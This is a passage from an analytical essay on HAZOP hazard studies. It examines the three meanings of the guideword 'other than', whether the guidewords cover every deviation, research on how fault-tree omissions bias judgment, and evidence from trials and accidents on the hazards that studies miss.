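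*Towards Mutation Analysis for Use Cases* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2016) came closest to testing coverage against a separate list. The researchers wanted to see how well inspection methods would catch defects deliberately inserted into software requirements. They first compiled 94 types of defect, based mainly on an IEEE standard for requirements documents. They then applied each basic guideword to each element in a formal grammar of the documents, which produced 189 ways of introducing a defect. Together these covered all 94 types, and the researchers used them to create 5,588 defective versions of seven sets of requirements.

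This is some evidence that a short list of guidewords can cover a long list of defects when the elements are well defined. It is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues wrote the defect list themselves and kept a combination only if they could interpret its result as a listed defect. A defect outside the list therefore could not have counted against the guidewords.

Other work formalises the methods used with the guidewords more than the guidewords themselves. Fencott and Hebbron, in *The application of HAZOP studies to integrated requirements models for control systems*, discuss combining HAZOP with a formal language for describing interacting processes. Aoanan (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP)*, sets out a traceable procedure in which the analyst applies each guideword to each output signal and follows the resulting failures through a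 network of functions. He demonstrates it on a car's lane-keeping system. His six basic guidewords are in ordinary English: no activation, autonomous activation, excessive, inadequate, different direction, and locked or frozen.

Aoanan's basic list of six words has no equivalent of "other than". Suppose the car should display one warning but displays another. No single word on the list describes this substitution, but "no activation" of the right warning and "autonomous activation" of the wrong one describe it together. Strict "other than" can be broken down in the same way, into "no" for the intended event and "as well as" for the unintended one. A single word for substitution is therefore convenient but not necessary for coverage.

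### The triviality argument

A list of guidewords is exhaustive if every deviation falls under at least one of its words. Adding a catch-all makes any list exhaustive, because the catch-all by definition covers whatever the other words miss. For example, replacing the eleven guidewords with "more" and "anything else" would give an exhaustive list, as would using the single word "different". The deviations that only the catch-all covers form the list's residual class.

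If "other than" is a catch-all, the standard list is exhaustive, but so is a list containing only "more" and "anything else". Exhaustiveness is therefore no reason to prefer the standard list. It also doesn't show that a study was thorough, because the list was exhaustive before the study began.

The argument has less force against the strict reading. In the grid, the definition of "other than" does not mention the other guidewords, so a deviation could have fallen outside all of them, and the mixed cell nearly did. Full coverage therefore counts in the list's favor, as it would not for a list of just "more" and "anything else", which covers every deviation by definition.

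Defenders of the standard words can also reply that a list should be judged by how little it leaves to its catch-all. Functional failure analysis, by comparison, has only three prompts, which are that a function is not provided, is provided when not required, or is provided incorrectly. Pumfrey calls the last of these "an awkward 'catch all'" and says that it can include wrong timing, incompleteness, asymmetry and unwanted side effects. HAZOP has more specific words for most of these. Wrong timing falls under "early" or "late", incompleteness under "part of", and side effects under "as well as". Asymmetry, such as a car's brakes gripping harder on the left, falls under "more" and "less" if the team treats each brake as a separate element. Pumfrey says that HAZOP's longer list gives more guidance, although he regards its "other than" as a catch-all too.

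This is a good reply, but it is hard to measure how little is left over. There is no natural way to count deviations, since water in the fuel could be one deviation or a separate one for every possible amount of water. Even if only one deviation were left over, it could still cause a catastrophic accident.

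## Three meanings of "other than"

Writers on HAZOP use "other than" in three ways, and how much the standard guidewords miss depends on which meaning is used. Pumfrey comes close to using all three on one page. His table of guidewords for process plants defines "other than" as a result other than the intention, which is roughly substitution. The example beside the definition is any state other than normal operation, such as start-up, shutdown or maintenance. In the paragraph below the table, he calls "other than" a catch-all.

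Each meaning gives the team in the refuelling example a different question:

| Meaning | Question for the team | When the team can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Complete substitution | What could take the place of the fuel, the pumping or either tank? | When it has considered every plausible substitute, or found a check that would stop them all |
| Another operating state | What could go wrong while the crew connect the hose, start the pump or clean the filter? | When it reaches the end of its list of states |
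| Catch-all | What else could go wrong that the other guidewords did not bring up? | When nobody has any more ideas |

### Complete substitution

Under BSI's main definition, the question is definite because it is only about what might replace one known thing, such as the fuel.

Sometimes the team can list every answer to "other than". In BSI's plastics example, an operator must put powder A in a blender. Staff are supposed to keep only powder A, colorant B and the finished blend nearby, so the operator can pick up only two wrong materials. The team asks for weekly housekeeping checks and suggests a different colour of bag for each material. When it applies "other than" to the blender, it finds only one in the plant, so the powder cannot go into the wrong one. The team notes that it should look again if anyone proposes a second blender.

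In other cases the list would be endless, as with the wrong materials a tanker could deliver in BSI's reactor example. The team there relies on the staff to check each delivery. If the check works, it stops every wrong material, including those nobody on the team thought of.

In this sense, "other than" covers only one type of deviation, so anyone who claims full coverage has to show that the other guidewords cover the remaining types.

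BSI defines "other than" more loosely in its table of example deviations, as achieving "a result other than the original intention". Taken literally, this describes every deviation, including a tank that gets too hot. BSI probably still meant substitution, since its example for the process industry is a transfer of the wrong material. But its example for programmable electronics, "incorrect" data or control signals, is much broader. In the same column, "more" and "less" refer to how fast the data arrive, so a reading that is too high or too low fits only under "other than".

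BSI's example of automatic train protection shows why this matters. The equipment compares the train's measured speed with the safe speed and applies the emergency brake if the train is going too fast. Under "other than", the team considers a locked wheel that suddenly releases and gives a confusing signal, and records that the equipment "may show wrong speed". "More" and "less" would have separated a reading that is too high, which would make the train brake unnecessarily, from one that is too low, which could let it keep speeding.

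Primatech's strict definition of "other than" requires "something quite different", but Primatech does not always follow it. It prefers "other than" for an incorrect ratio of materials, although it also allows "more", "less" and "reverse". A ratio of 3 to 1 instead of 2 to 1 is hardly something quite different. Pumfrey classifies an incorrect ratio as "part of".

### States other than normal operation

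Pumfrey gives no source for reading "other than" as start-up, shutdown or maintenance. For the method in general, he refers readers to the Chemical Industries Association's 1977 guide and a short introduction by Kletz. Rausand (2005) lists Kletz's *Hazop and Hazan* as the first main textbook. Pumfrey also adapts a sample worksheet from Kletz, but the worksheet uses only the guidewords "none" and "more". His reading of "other than" may well come from this early literature, but his citations do not establish that.

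In 1990, Lihou's *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time* defined "other" differently, for studies of operating tasks. There it meant that someone carries out an inappropriate operation, or that a step goes wrong, as when material goes where it should not. Lihou dealt with start-up and shutdown separately, recommending that each procedure be drawn as a flowchart and all the guidewords applied to its steps. He called this a task HAZOP.

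Lihou's approach fits better with the IEC's definition of a guideword as a type of deviation. Starting a plant is not a deviation, because its designers intend it to start, but the intent changes during start-up. An empty pipe may be normal at the beginning and a serious problem an hour later, so a team has to work out what should happen during start-up before it can look for departures. A team would need both steps to find the siphoning in the Ministry of Defence's refuelling sheet. The deviation is "reverse flow", but it occurs only when the crew disconnect the hose, which is not part of normal pumping.

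This makes "other than" a much larger question than it looks. If start-up, shutdown and maintenance each have the same four elements as normal pumping, examining them properly would add 132 combinations to the refuelling node's 44. A team that tries to cover them all in one worksheet row can only skim them.

The checklist of states is short, but the published versions differ. BSI mentions start-up, standby, normal shutdown and emergency shutdown. Pumfrey's examples include maintenance but not standby or emergency shutdown. A team can tell when it has finished either list, but not whether the list left out any states.

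This reading helps the coverage claim meet one of the IEC's two conditions but may make the other harder to meet. It helps the elements cover all relevant aspects of the intent, since written intents usually describe only normal operation. But if "other than" refers to operating states, no guideword is left to prompt the team to think of the wrong material. "No" and "as well as" together still describe that deviation, so the classification claim holds, but the prompting claim is weaker. In Pumfrey's table, the examples for the remaining guidewords include impurities and missing components but not the delivery of an entirely different material.

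### Whatever the other words missed

Pumfrey writes that "other than", as a catch-all, needs careful interpretation to identify "situations not prompted by the rest of the guide words". The word "prompted" matters because a guideword can cover a situation without making the team think of it. For example, polymerisation in a pipe falls under "as well as", so it does not belong to the residual class. But if "as well as" made a team think only of foaming, "other than" gives the team another chance to think of polymerisation.

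A catch-all can therefore cover types of deviation that no other guideword describes, and it can give the team a second chance to find deviations it overlooked. If the team has stated the intent fully, almost no deviations are of the first kind, because the other ten guidewords, sometimes in pairs, can already describe every departure from the intent. Most of the catch-all's practical value must then come from helping the team find what it overlooked.

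This also means the right answers differ from team to team. A team that has already thought of polymerisation will have something else left to find. Nobody can list the answers beforehand, and an empty row could mean either that nothing was left to find or that the team wanted to end the session.

BSI's worksheet for an emergency plan on an offshore platform contains a good and a bad answer to "other than". The plan uses a general alarm to alert everyone and a separate alarm to tell them to prepare to abandon the platform. When the team applies "other than" to sounding the general alarm, it realises that the abandonment alarm could sound by mistake and some people might leave. The team recommends changing the logic so that the abandonment alarm can sound only after the general one.

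When the team applies "other than" to the alarm's inputs, it records the deviation as "Other than inputs", the causes as "Multiple" and the consequence as "Depends on inputs". The team suggests considering a different type of wiring, but a reader could not tell from this row what might go wrong. The row shows how a team can fill in an entry for "other than" without identifying a deviation, though it is not evidence about real studies because BSI simplified its examples for illustration.

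On its own, Lihou's phrase "step goes wrong" has the same problem, because it also covers a step that someone skips, repeats or does too early. His example of misdirected material narrows the meaning.

The catch-all reading makes the classification claim true by definition, but it also invites the objection that the study has gone back to brainstorming.

### The gasket and the chemical reaction

Primatech applies "other than" to the maintenance step of replacing a gasket (a seal between two sections of pipe). It gives the deviation as "Incorrect Gasket Specification", meaning that someone fits the wrong type. It warns that a novice may answer "leak", which is a consequence of the deviation and not a deviation itself.

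Even this simple answer depends on how the team divides the intent. If the intention is to replace the gasket, the crew have partly succeeded, because they have removed the old gasket and installed a new one. Primatech's strict definition requires that no part of the intention is achieved, so it fits only if the team considers the gasket's specification alone and finds that the new gasket has a different one.

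If "other than" means a state other than normal operation, it adds little here, because replacing a gasket is already maintenance. If it means anything else that could go wrong, it covers the wrong gasket but also makes "leak" seem a reasonable answer. The choice of answer affects what the team recommends, because "incorrect specification" suggests checking the part before fitting it, while "leak" suggests detecting the escape afterwards.

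The same event can also be a deviation in one study and a cause in another. Primatech gives the example of a check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction. Installing the valve backwards is a deviation under "reverse" in a study of the maintenance procedure, but a cause of "no flow" in a study of the pipe. Similarly, a wrong gasket would be a cause of leakage in the pipe study.

In Primatech's other example, a team can identify a chemical reaction through "as well as flow", or through "other than flow" if the reaction happens instead of the flow. Primatech rewrites both as "Chemical Reaction". "More flow" would not suit this deviation because it refers to a quantity.

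This overlap does not affect the classification claim, which allows a deviation to fall under several guidewords. It may even help with prompting, because a team that misses the reaction under one guideword can find it under the other. The main drawback is that the study takes longer.

The overlap can cause trouble if a team treats the two reactions as the same because they share a name. Suppose a monomer begins to polymerise while it is still flowing at the normal rate. A low-flow alarm would not sound, although a temperature sensor might detect the heat. If the polymer then blocks the pipe, the flow stops and the alarm sounds, but the reaction may continue in the trapped liquid. A team that writes "see above" in the second row could list the alarm as a safeguard for both cases, although it provides protection in only one. The cross-references that BSI recommends are useful only if the team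 first checks that the causes, consequences and safeguards match.

Overlap also makes it hard to measure what each guideword contributes. One team might record a reaction under "as well as" while another records the same reaction under "other than". Their counts of hazards by guideword would then differ even though both teams found the same hazard.

### Definitions in the current standard

Primatech's comparison of the IEC's 2001 and 2016 editions lists no change to the meaning of "other than", so the formal definition is still complete substitution. The looser wording in the table of examples is probably unchanged too.

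However, the new edition has extra prompts and a final "common sense check" for the questions people have asked under the other two meanings. After finishing each part of the system, the team also considers things like isolation, noise and lighting. A team that follows this advice can reserve "other than" for substitution.

It is less certain that teams will do so. The 2016 edition adds a worked example about a procedure for sounding train horns in a yard where trains are parked. Primatech calls this example "problematic" and complains that it confuses guidewords with deviations. Primatech prefers the older plastics example, which the new edition keeps.

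Study leaders can remove much of the ambiguity. The 2001 edition told them to define and document what each combination of guideword and element means, and to list every sensible interpretation if there is more than one. The 2016 edition adds that the leader will generally choose the applicable combinations beforehand. Primatech thinks the team should still be able to suggest further interpretations, and warns that US regulators may cite companies that do not allow this.

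The leader of the refuelling study could list "wrong fuel" and "wrong tank" in the plan for substitution, and "connecting the hose" and "cleaning the filter" for operating states. No leader can list the items for a catch-all in the plan, because what is left over depends on what the team thinks of during the session.

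## Whether a catch-all turns the study back into brainstorming

If the answers to "other than" depend on what people happen to think of that day, the guideword may add little to plain brainstorming, in which a group discusses whatever worries them about a broad topic without a worksheet or list of questions. ICI developed HAZOP partly because the quality of its earlier reviews depended too much on who attended, so a catch-all that brought this problem back would be a defect.

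### The objection in four steps

The objection runs as follows:

1. A team can claim to have covered a type of deviation only if it asked a definite question about that type.
2. When a team reaches a catch-all, it asks no definite question.
3. What it finds there therefore depends on who is present.
4. So for whatever the catch-all is supposed to pick up, a HAZOP supports no stronger claim than a brainstorming session would.

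The objection challenges only the prompting claim, since a catch-all makes the classification claim true by definition. It also doesn't affect the rest of the worksheet, because a team that has worked carefully through "no flow" and "reverse flow" keeps those results even if it wastes its time on "other than".

### How definite the question is

The catch-all question is narrower than a brainstorming prompt because the team asks it about one element with a stated intent. Answers to "What could go wrong with the refuelling?" might include slippery decks, bad weather and tired crew. Most of those don't answer "What else could be wrong with the fuel oil?", and the team can judge each answer against the design intent. The New South Wales Department of Planning similarly confines the discussion of each guideword to the marked pipeline, the vessels at its ends and the equipment in between. The team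 also repeats the question for each element, so in a study of 30 nodes with four elements each, it would ask the question 120 times, while a brainstorming group might consider its topic only once.

However, the element narrows only the subject of the question, not the kind of deviation the team should look for. BSI's definition requires a guideword to specify a particular type of deviation. "Anything else" doesn't specify one, so a pure catch-all is not a guideword. "Other than" meets the definition only when it means substitution.

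Answers to the catch-all can depend on the order of the examination in a way that answers to "reverse" do not. BSI says that in principle the results should be the same whether the team goes element by element or guideword by guideword. This is plausible for "reverse", because whether fuel can siphon back through the hose does not depend on what the team has discussed. But the "else" in "what else could go wrong?" refers to everything the team has already discussed. Suppose the team examines the fuel first and finds nothing to add under the catch-all. An hour later, while discussing a blocked filter in the pumping step, someone wonders whether rust from the tanker's tank could be in the fuel. If the team had saved all its catch-all questions for the end, it would have had that answer when it asked about the fuel.

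If the catch-all always comes last, the team will tend to face its least structured question when it is most tired. BSI says that a study's success depends strongly on the team's alertness and concentration, and recommends limiting the length of sessions.

The weakest part of the objection is the requirement that a guideword give the team a definite question. Like "other than", "as well as" combined with "flow" does not identify a single event, so the team still has to think of polymerisation. Even "no flow", which specifies the deviation, leaves the team to think of the closed valve, the blocked filter and the failed pump. If any open question turns a study into brainstorming, then most of HAZOP is brainstorming and the catch-all is no different from the rest. This is a good defence of "other than", but it is awkward for anyone who promises complete coverage, because it implies that the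 other ten words also depend on what the team happens to think of.

### Guided brainstorming from the start

Much of this is already in official guidance. The New South Wales Department of Planning describes HAZOP as a brainstorming approach built around guidewords, in which the team asks "what if" questions. It lists both "relevant guide words" and "conditions conducive to brainstorming" among the key elements of a study. BSI calls the examination "a creative process" and says the technique aims to stimulate participants' imagination systematically.

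HAZOP already relies on brainstorming, but that does not fully answer the objection, because a catch-all makes the team do more of it. In BSI's description, the team uses the guidewords to identify deviations and then uses the deviations as "triggering devices" for imagining causes and consequences. When the team applies "reverse" to pumping, the grid gives them backward flow, and they have to imagine only the siphoning. With a catch-all, they have to imagine the backward flow too, so they lose the grid's help in identifying deviations, which is the step it exists for.

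BSI also separates HAZOP from looser methods. It lists "what-if" analysis as a different technique, suitable when little information is available or a less detailed analysis will do, and it objects to calling checklist-based studies HAZOPs. It attributes the strength of a method like HAZOP to the discipline of examining the system one step at a time. A catch-all is still a step in the study, but it gives the team very little structure to follow.

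Nobody disputes that the results depend on who is present, and the guidance treats this as something to manage. The New South Wales department recommends a team of about five to eight people from engineering, management and operations, so that the team does not overlook events for lack of expertise. When a HAZOP is a condition of planning consent, the department typically requires the developer to submit the chairperson's name for approval before the study begins. BSI allows specialists to attend only part of a study, and asks for a list of the people at each session.

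A team member's absence does more harm under a catch-all than under the other guidewords, though. Suppose a corrosion specialist misses a session. When the team applies "less" to the flow, it may miss corrosion as a cause, but it will still have an entry for low flow, with other causes and perhaps an alarm that would detect the problem whatever caused it. If only the specialist would have raised corrosion under the catch-all, there will be no entry for it.

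### Fixing the words before the session

BSI allows extra guidewords "provided they are identified before the examination commences". It doesn't explain this rule, but a possible reason is that if a leader adds a guideword at the twelfth node, the first eleven nodes have no entries for it. Someone reading the worksheets later might think the team had applied the guideword at those nodes and found no problems.

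A catch-all technically follows this rule, since the leader puts "other than" on the list before the study starts. But the team can also use it to get around the rule by introducing new types of question halfway through. Suppose that at the twelfth node someone answers the catch-all with static electricity, because fuel can pick up a charge as it passes through a filter, and a spark could ignite the vapour. This is an excellent answer, but it probably also applies to several earlier nodes, where nobody thought of it. If the leader had planned "static charge" as a guideword, the team would have asked about it at every node.

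The leader can fix this by treating the new answer as a guideword and applying it to the earlier nodes. BSI does not require this. It describes a similar task, in which a team deals with linked systems by carrying the implications of a deviation from one part to another, but says that in practice "this is frequently not done".

How specific the planned words should be is a separate choice. BSI warns against guidewords that are too specific or too general, and both problems can arise with the fuel oil. If a leader asks about "petrol instead of diesel", the team could settle the question in a minute by looking at how the crew check deliveries, but it might never consider the wrong grade of diesel. "Different fuel", read loosely, would cover petrol, the wrong grade, water, dirt and fuel that is too warm, but suggest none of them. "Wrong fuel" is somewhere in between. BSI gives no rule for finding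 the right level.

The standard suggests where the more specific words could come from. The leader may arrange a search of databases for incidents involving the same or similar technologies. The information given to the team should include known hazards of similar systems, and the team should review known hazards and areas of concern at the start of a meeting. A leader who found three reports of fires caused by static electricity could plan a question about static and leave the catch-all for whatever remained.

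This may well be the best of both approaches. But a longer list can also look more complete, so the team may expect less from the catch-all and give it less thought. Psychologists have studied a closely related problem for almost fifty years.

### What people put under "all other problems"

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree of possible causes for a car failing to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment and its results.

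The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "All Other Problems". One group of students saw this tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". Each person then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown, including "other".

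Removing a cause from the tree doesn't stop it from happening, so its share of failures should move to "other". In the full tree, students attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". People who saw a tree without the first three branches should therefore have given "other" about 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table compares each group's answer with two benchmarks. The "ignored" column, calculated here from the published figures, shows the share "other" would have received if people had forgotten the missing branches completely and scaled up the remaining shares to 100%. The last column shows the share it should have received, with every missing cause moved into it.

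| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if ignored | Actual "other" | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first row responded almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist. They attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, the same figure that simple scaling gives. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh by the "ignored" benchmark, since the mechanics gave "other" about twice the share they would have given it if they had ignored the missing causes entirely. They still gave it less than half of what they should have. The exact figures deserve little weight because only 16 mechanics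 saw the pruned tree and 13 saw the full one.

The "fully adjusted" figures test consistency between the two groups. They come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so they may be wrong about real cars. The full tree may also have made its readers exaggerate the causes it listed. But the two groups gave very different answers about the same cars, and their diagrams differed only in which causes they named.

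A second study repeated the result and found another that matters more for safety. Pruning causes from the tree also lowered people's estimates of how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason.

### Why the missing causes disappeared

The lesson for HAZOP depends on why people assigned so little probability to "other", and psychologists have disagreed about this. The original researchers pointed to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come easily to mind. On this account, people don't think of a faulty starter motor unless the diagram mentions one. If the same thing happens in a HAZOP, the catch-all will help little, because the team will not think of the deviations that the other guidewords leave out.

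Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may instead be redrawing the categories. Suppose a loose wire between the battery and the starter motor stops a car from starting. Someone with the full tree might count this fault under the starting system, while someone whose tree lacks that branch could reasonably count it under the battery. The second person has still thought of the fault. In a HAZOP this would be fairly harmless, since a leak that the team records under "less" instead of "other than" is still on the worksheet.

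Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. To isolate availability, they had people generate causes, and to measure ambiguity, they had people sort causes into categories. They also varied the credibility of the cover story, in case people assumed that a believable diagram would not omit anything important. They found that availability was a broad threat to the estimates and that ambiguity added to the problem when a tree's designers could not remove it, while credibility explained none of the shortfall.

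The result for availability is the most relevant to HAZOP, because it links the low estimates to the causes people can think of themselves. The result for credibility only partly reassures defenders of the standard guidewords, who might worry that teams trust the list too much. An experimenter's diagram of a car does not have the authority of an international standard, and a study team may have worked with the same eleven words for years.

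Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put the effect into a general theory of probability judgment. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If s(H) is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description H, and s(A) is the strength for its alternative A, then the judged probability of H is

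P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Listing the contents of a vague description usually brings more evidence to mind, so its judged probability rises. In an invented example for the refuelling, the problems already on the worksheet have a support of 6 and "anything else" has a support of 1, so the team gives "anything else" a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. If someone replaces "anything else" with static charge, the wrong tank and a drifting ship, each with a support of 1, their combined probability is 3/9, or about 33%, even though nothing about the ships has changed. Tversky and Koehler found that this effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. The car experiment produced large gaps even though it asked for numbers out of 100, a frequency format that should reduce them.

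A third account makes the experiments less relevant to catch-alls. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argue that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. "Other" would start at about 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, so its share could rise when branches are removed even if nobody thinks about the missing causes. This may explain some of the mechanics' apparent awareness. Across five studies, they found that the bias decreased with knowledge of the subject but still affected leading experts in decision analysis, and that the older explanations could not fully account for it.

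These accounts can all be partly true. Whatever the mechanism, knowledge seems to reduce the problem without removing it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased when a fault tree omitted categories, but did not fully adjust for the omissions. This is a reason to put experienced people on a HAZOP team without treating their experience as proof that nothing is missing.

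### Estimating and finding are different tasks

None of these experiments was a HAZOP. Participants in the car study estimated how often problems occur, while a HAZOP team has to think of the problems. Someone could give "other" far too small a share and still name ten things that belong in it if asked, and a cautious person might give it 50% without being able to name anything. Participants in the car study also judged a diagram without colleagues from other disciplines to suggest what they had forgotten.

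The two tasks overlap when a team decides when to stop. The leader has to judge whether another ten minutes on "other than" would be worthwhile, even though nobody on a HAZOP team writes down the probability that something remains there. If ten specific rows have made the remainder look small, the leader will move on too soon. The second car study suggests a similar risk for managers who read the finished worksheets, since a tidy list with an empty last row may make the whole system seem safer than it is.

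A team's confidence that nothing remains to be found is not much help either. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but were right only 73%. In a second experiment, people who had first heard a lecture on probability and how to state odds were right 81% of the time at the same odds. Judging causes of death is very different from judging whether a worksheet is complete, but engineers' certainty that they have covered everything is probably unreliable too.

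Experiments on idea generation come closer to what a HAZOP team does. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming*, Dennis and colleagues (1996) had groups type their ideas into linked computers. Some groups received the whole topic at once, and others received it one part at a time. Those given the parts produced more ideas. This result supports using a grid of elements and guidewords rather than an open discussion, and suggests that a leader should split a catch-all into smaller questions where possible.

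This kind of experiment does not show that the catch-all works, because it compares named parts with an undivided topic, whereas a HAZOP team reaches "anything else" after it has worked through the named parts. A team could also produce more ideas without finding more of the important ones, for example by listing 20 trivial problems with a hose and missing the one that starts a fire.

A more direct test would have several teams study the same node with the same ten guidewords. Half the teams would then apply a catch-all to each element in turn, while the other half spent the same amount of time brainstorming about the node as a whole. Independent engineers would compare the new deviations that each half found. If there was no difference, the reply that the catch-all is "still tied to one element" would be much weaker.

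### What survives of the objection

The objection fails when "other than" means substitution. The question "What could take the place of the fuel?" is at least as definite as "What could be in the fuel as well?", and a team can often address it with a check that stops every substitute.

The evidence does not show that a catch-all is no better than brainstorming. The team asks about small subjects, asks repeatedly, and has just spent time thinking about how each one could fail. Research on splitting topics suggests that at least some of this should help, but experiments on cars and general topics cannot show how much.

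The guidewords and the catch-all do still differ in the rows where the team finds nothing. In a full record, an empty row for "reverse" applied to the pumping means the team considered backward flow and found no credible way for it to happen. Another engineer can check that conclusion by looking at the valves and the procedure, without knowing who was at the meeting. An empty catch-all row means only that the people at the meeting had no further ideas, and the only way to check whether they missed something is to ask somebody else.

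## What accidents and trials show about missed deviations

Researchers have compared HAZOP studies with accident reports, the results of other methods and the work of a second team, and each kind of comparison has revealed hazards that a study missed. The number of missed hazards alone doesn't show whether the guidewords were at fault, because a study can miss a deviation for other reasons.

### Why a study misses a deviation

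The table uses the refuelling example to separate six causes.

| Cause of the miss | Example | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing word | The leader leaves out "other than", and no remaining word makes the team think of the wrong fuel | Another guideword |
| Missing element | Nobody lists the air vent on the ship's tank | A fuller statement of the intent |
| Skipped word | "Reverse" is on the list, but a tired team passes over it at the hose | A leader who checks every combination |
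| Failed prompt | The team applies "as well as" to the fuel and thinks of water but not rust | More knowledge in the room, or a more specific question |
| Outside the study | The team never examines the cleaning of the filter | A wider scope |
| Found and dropped | The team thinks of siphoning but wrongly decides that it cannot happen | Better evidence and follow-up |

A missed deviation counts fully against the guidewords only if no guideword covers it, and partly if one does but failed to prompt the team, since a more specific word might have worked. Rae (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, similarly distinguishes gaps inside an analysis from hazards that lie outside it or get lost when analysts simplify the system. Rae offers this as an opinion from experience, without strong evidence.

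If "other than" is read as a catch-all, it covers every deviation, so every missed deviation counts as the team's fault and no accident could show that the guidewords are insufficient. Accidents and trials can therefore test the guidewords only if "other than" is read strictly.

### A distillation unit in Denmark

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) give the fullest explanations of individual misses in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*. At a Danish chemical plant, they applied several methods in turn to a new unit that separated methanol from an organic product in batches. They then worked out why the later methods found problems that the HAZOP had missed.

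The team's HAZOP used a fixed list of disturbances instead of the general guidewords. For each tank, pump or closed-off section of pipe, the team considered changes in conditions such as temperature, pressure, level and mixing. The list for pipes included "no flow", "reverse flow" and "wrong substance". The last of these is the guideword "other than", in its strict sense, already applied to a material.

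The team next carried out an action error analysis. For each step of the operating procedure, they considered what would happen if the operator omitted it, did it too early or too late, did too much or too little, or acted on the wrong object. The HAZOP had led to 12 changes to the unit, and the action error analysis led to 23.

The second set of prompts is very close to the standard guidewords. "Omitted" is "no", "too much" is "more", and "wrong object" is "other than". The main difference was what the team applied them to. The team had no operating procedures at the time of the HAZOP, so it had no steps to examine. It hardly considered that anyone would open a particular valve, so it never asked what would happen if the valve stayed open afterwards. The missing element was the step "close the valve", and applying "no" to it would have raised the question.

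Other misses had different causes. "Breach of vessel boundary" was on the HAZOP list, but the team did not apply it directly to every vessel. The HAZOP missed the need for a vacuum breaker on a storage tank because the study stopped at a boundary that the action error analysis crossed.

The most alarming problem was that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle and release boiling methanol. A check revealed this just before the unit started up. The team had noted the general problem months earlier but dropped it. The action sheet was ambiguous, and partial fixes had made a complete solution seem less urgent. The team had also recognised that the product could freeze and block the condenser, but expected the cooling water to be warm enough to prevent it. In operation, the water was sometimes colder than expected, and blockages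 were more frequent.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that existing HAZOP procedures were "internally complete" when the analyst had described the plant fully. Gaps arose when the description omitted something, such as a place where material could collect, a property of a substance or a route by which energy could move. Each omission is a missing column in the HAZOP grid. The team's own forms omitted height, for instance, so they overlooked methanol running back down a riser through a pump.

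The HAZOP and action error analysis together found 99% of the roughly 200 significant hazards identifiable from diagrams. About 20 more were found only during commissioning, which lowers the share found by the two analyses to about 90%. One problem found during commissioning was a drain placed so that hot water would hit a nearby pipe and splash the operator. The drawings did not show the layout in enough detail to reveal it.

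Both percentages are accurate only if no hazards remained to be found. Taylor and colleagues wrote just after the unit had started up and called their work a "Half Term Report", so any hazard that appeared later would lower the figures. The same small group also carried out both analyses, and probably did the second one better because they had done the first.

The project also included an unplanned test of prompting. An earlier HAZOP of similar distillation equipment, for a plant the company never built, recorded nine possible disturbances and led to two changes. For the later study, the analysts printed a list of common causes on the worksheets, and the team recorded 19 disturbances and made 12 changes. The analysts thought the list was most useful near the end of a long session, when imagination and patience were running out. This suggests that some of the earlier misses occurred because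 the prompts failed to bring the disturbances to mind. However, the team had more experience by the later study and spent longer on each piece of equipment, which may explain part of the increase.

### How often teams agree with each other and with accidents

In Finland, Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, his 1985 dissertation, tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. He had analysts study the same object independently, and he compared their findings with those of other methods and with real accidents. This gave three measures:

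- reliability: of all the hazards found in the experiment, the share that one analyst or team found;
- coverage: of the hazards within a method's scope, the share that the method found;
- validity: of the hazards in accident reports, the share that the method found.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports Suokas's results for HAZOP as 89% coverage and 71% validity. Reliability reached 100% for hazards in only one of three experiments. It fell as low as 50% when Suokas also included deviations and lasting workplace features that make accidents more likely.

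The reliability figures are the most useful for judging the guidewords. Analysts who used the same method on the same object had much the same prompts, so a missing guideword probably doesn't explain why one saw a deviation that another missed. They may have divided the system differently, skipped combinations or had different ideas. Suokas connected many of the omissions with the search procedure, which he considered closer to a heuristic than an algorithm, meaning that it suggests where to look but doesn't determine what the analyst will find.

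Measuring reliability cannot detect a guideword that is missing for everyone, because all the analysts would miss the deviation and still agree. Measuring validity can, because accidents do not depend on the word list. The 71% and 89% figures use different sets of hazards, so the 18-point difference between them does not show how many hazards fall outside HAZOP's scope.

A later project relied more heavily on accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*) collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a databank. For each contributor to an incident, they judged whether HAZOP or one of three other methods would have identified it in a plant-wide study. The other methods were a technique that examines component failures, one that examines management oversight, and action error analysis.

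| Part of the system | Share of contributors identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human activity | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

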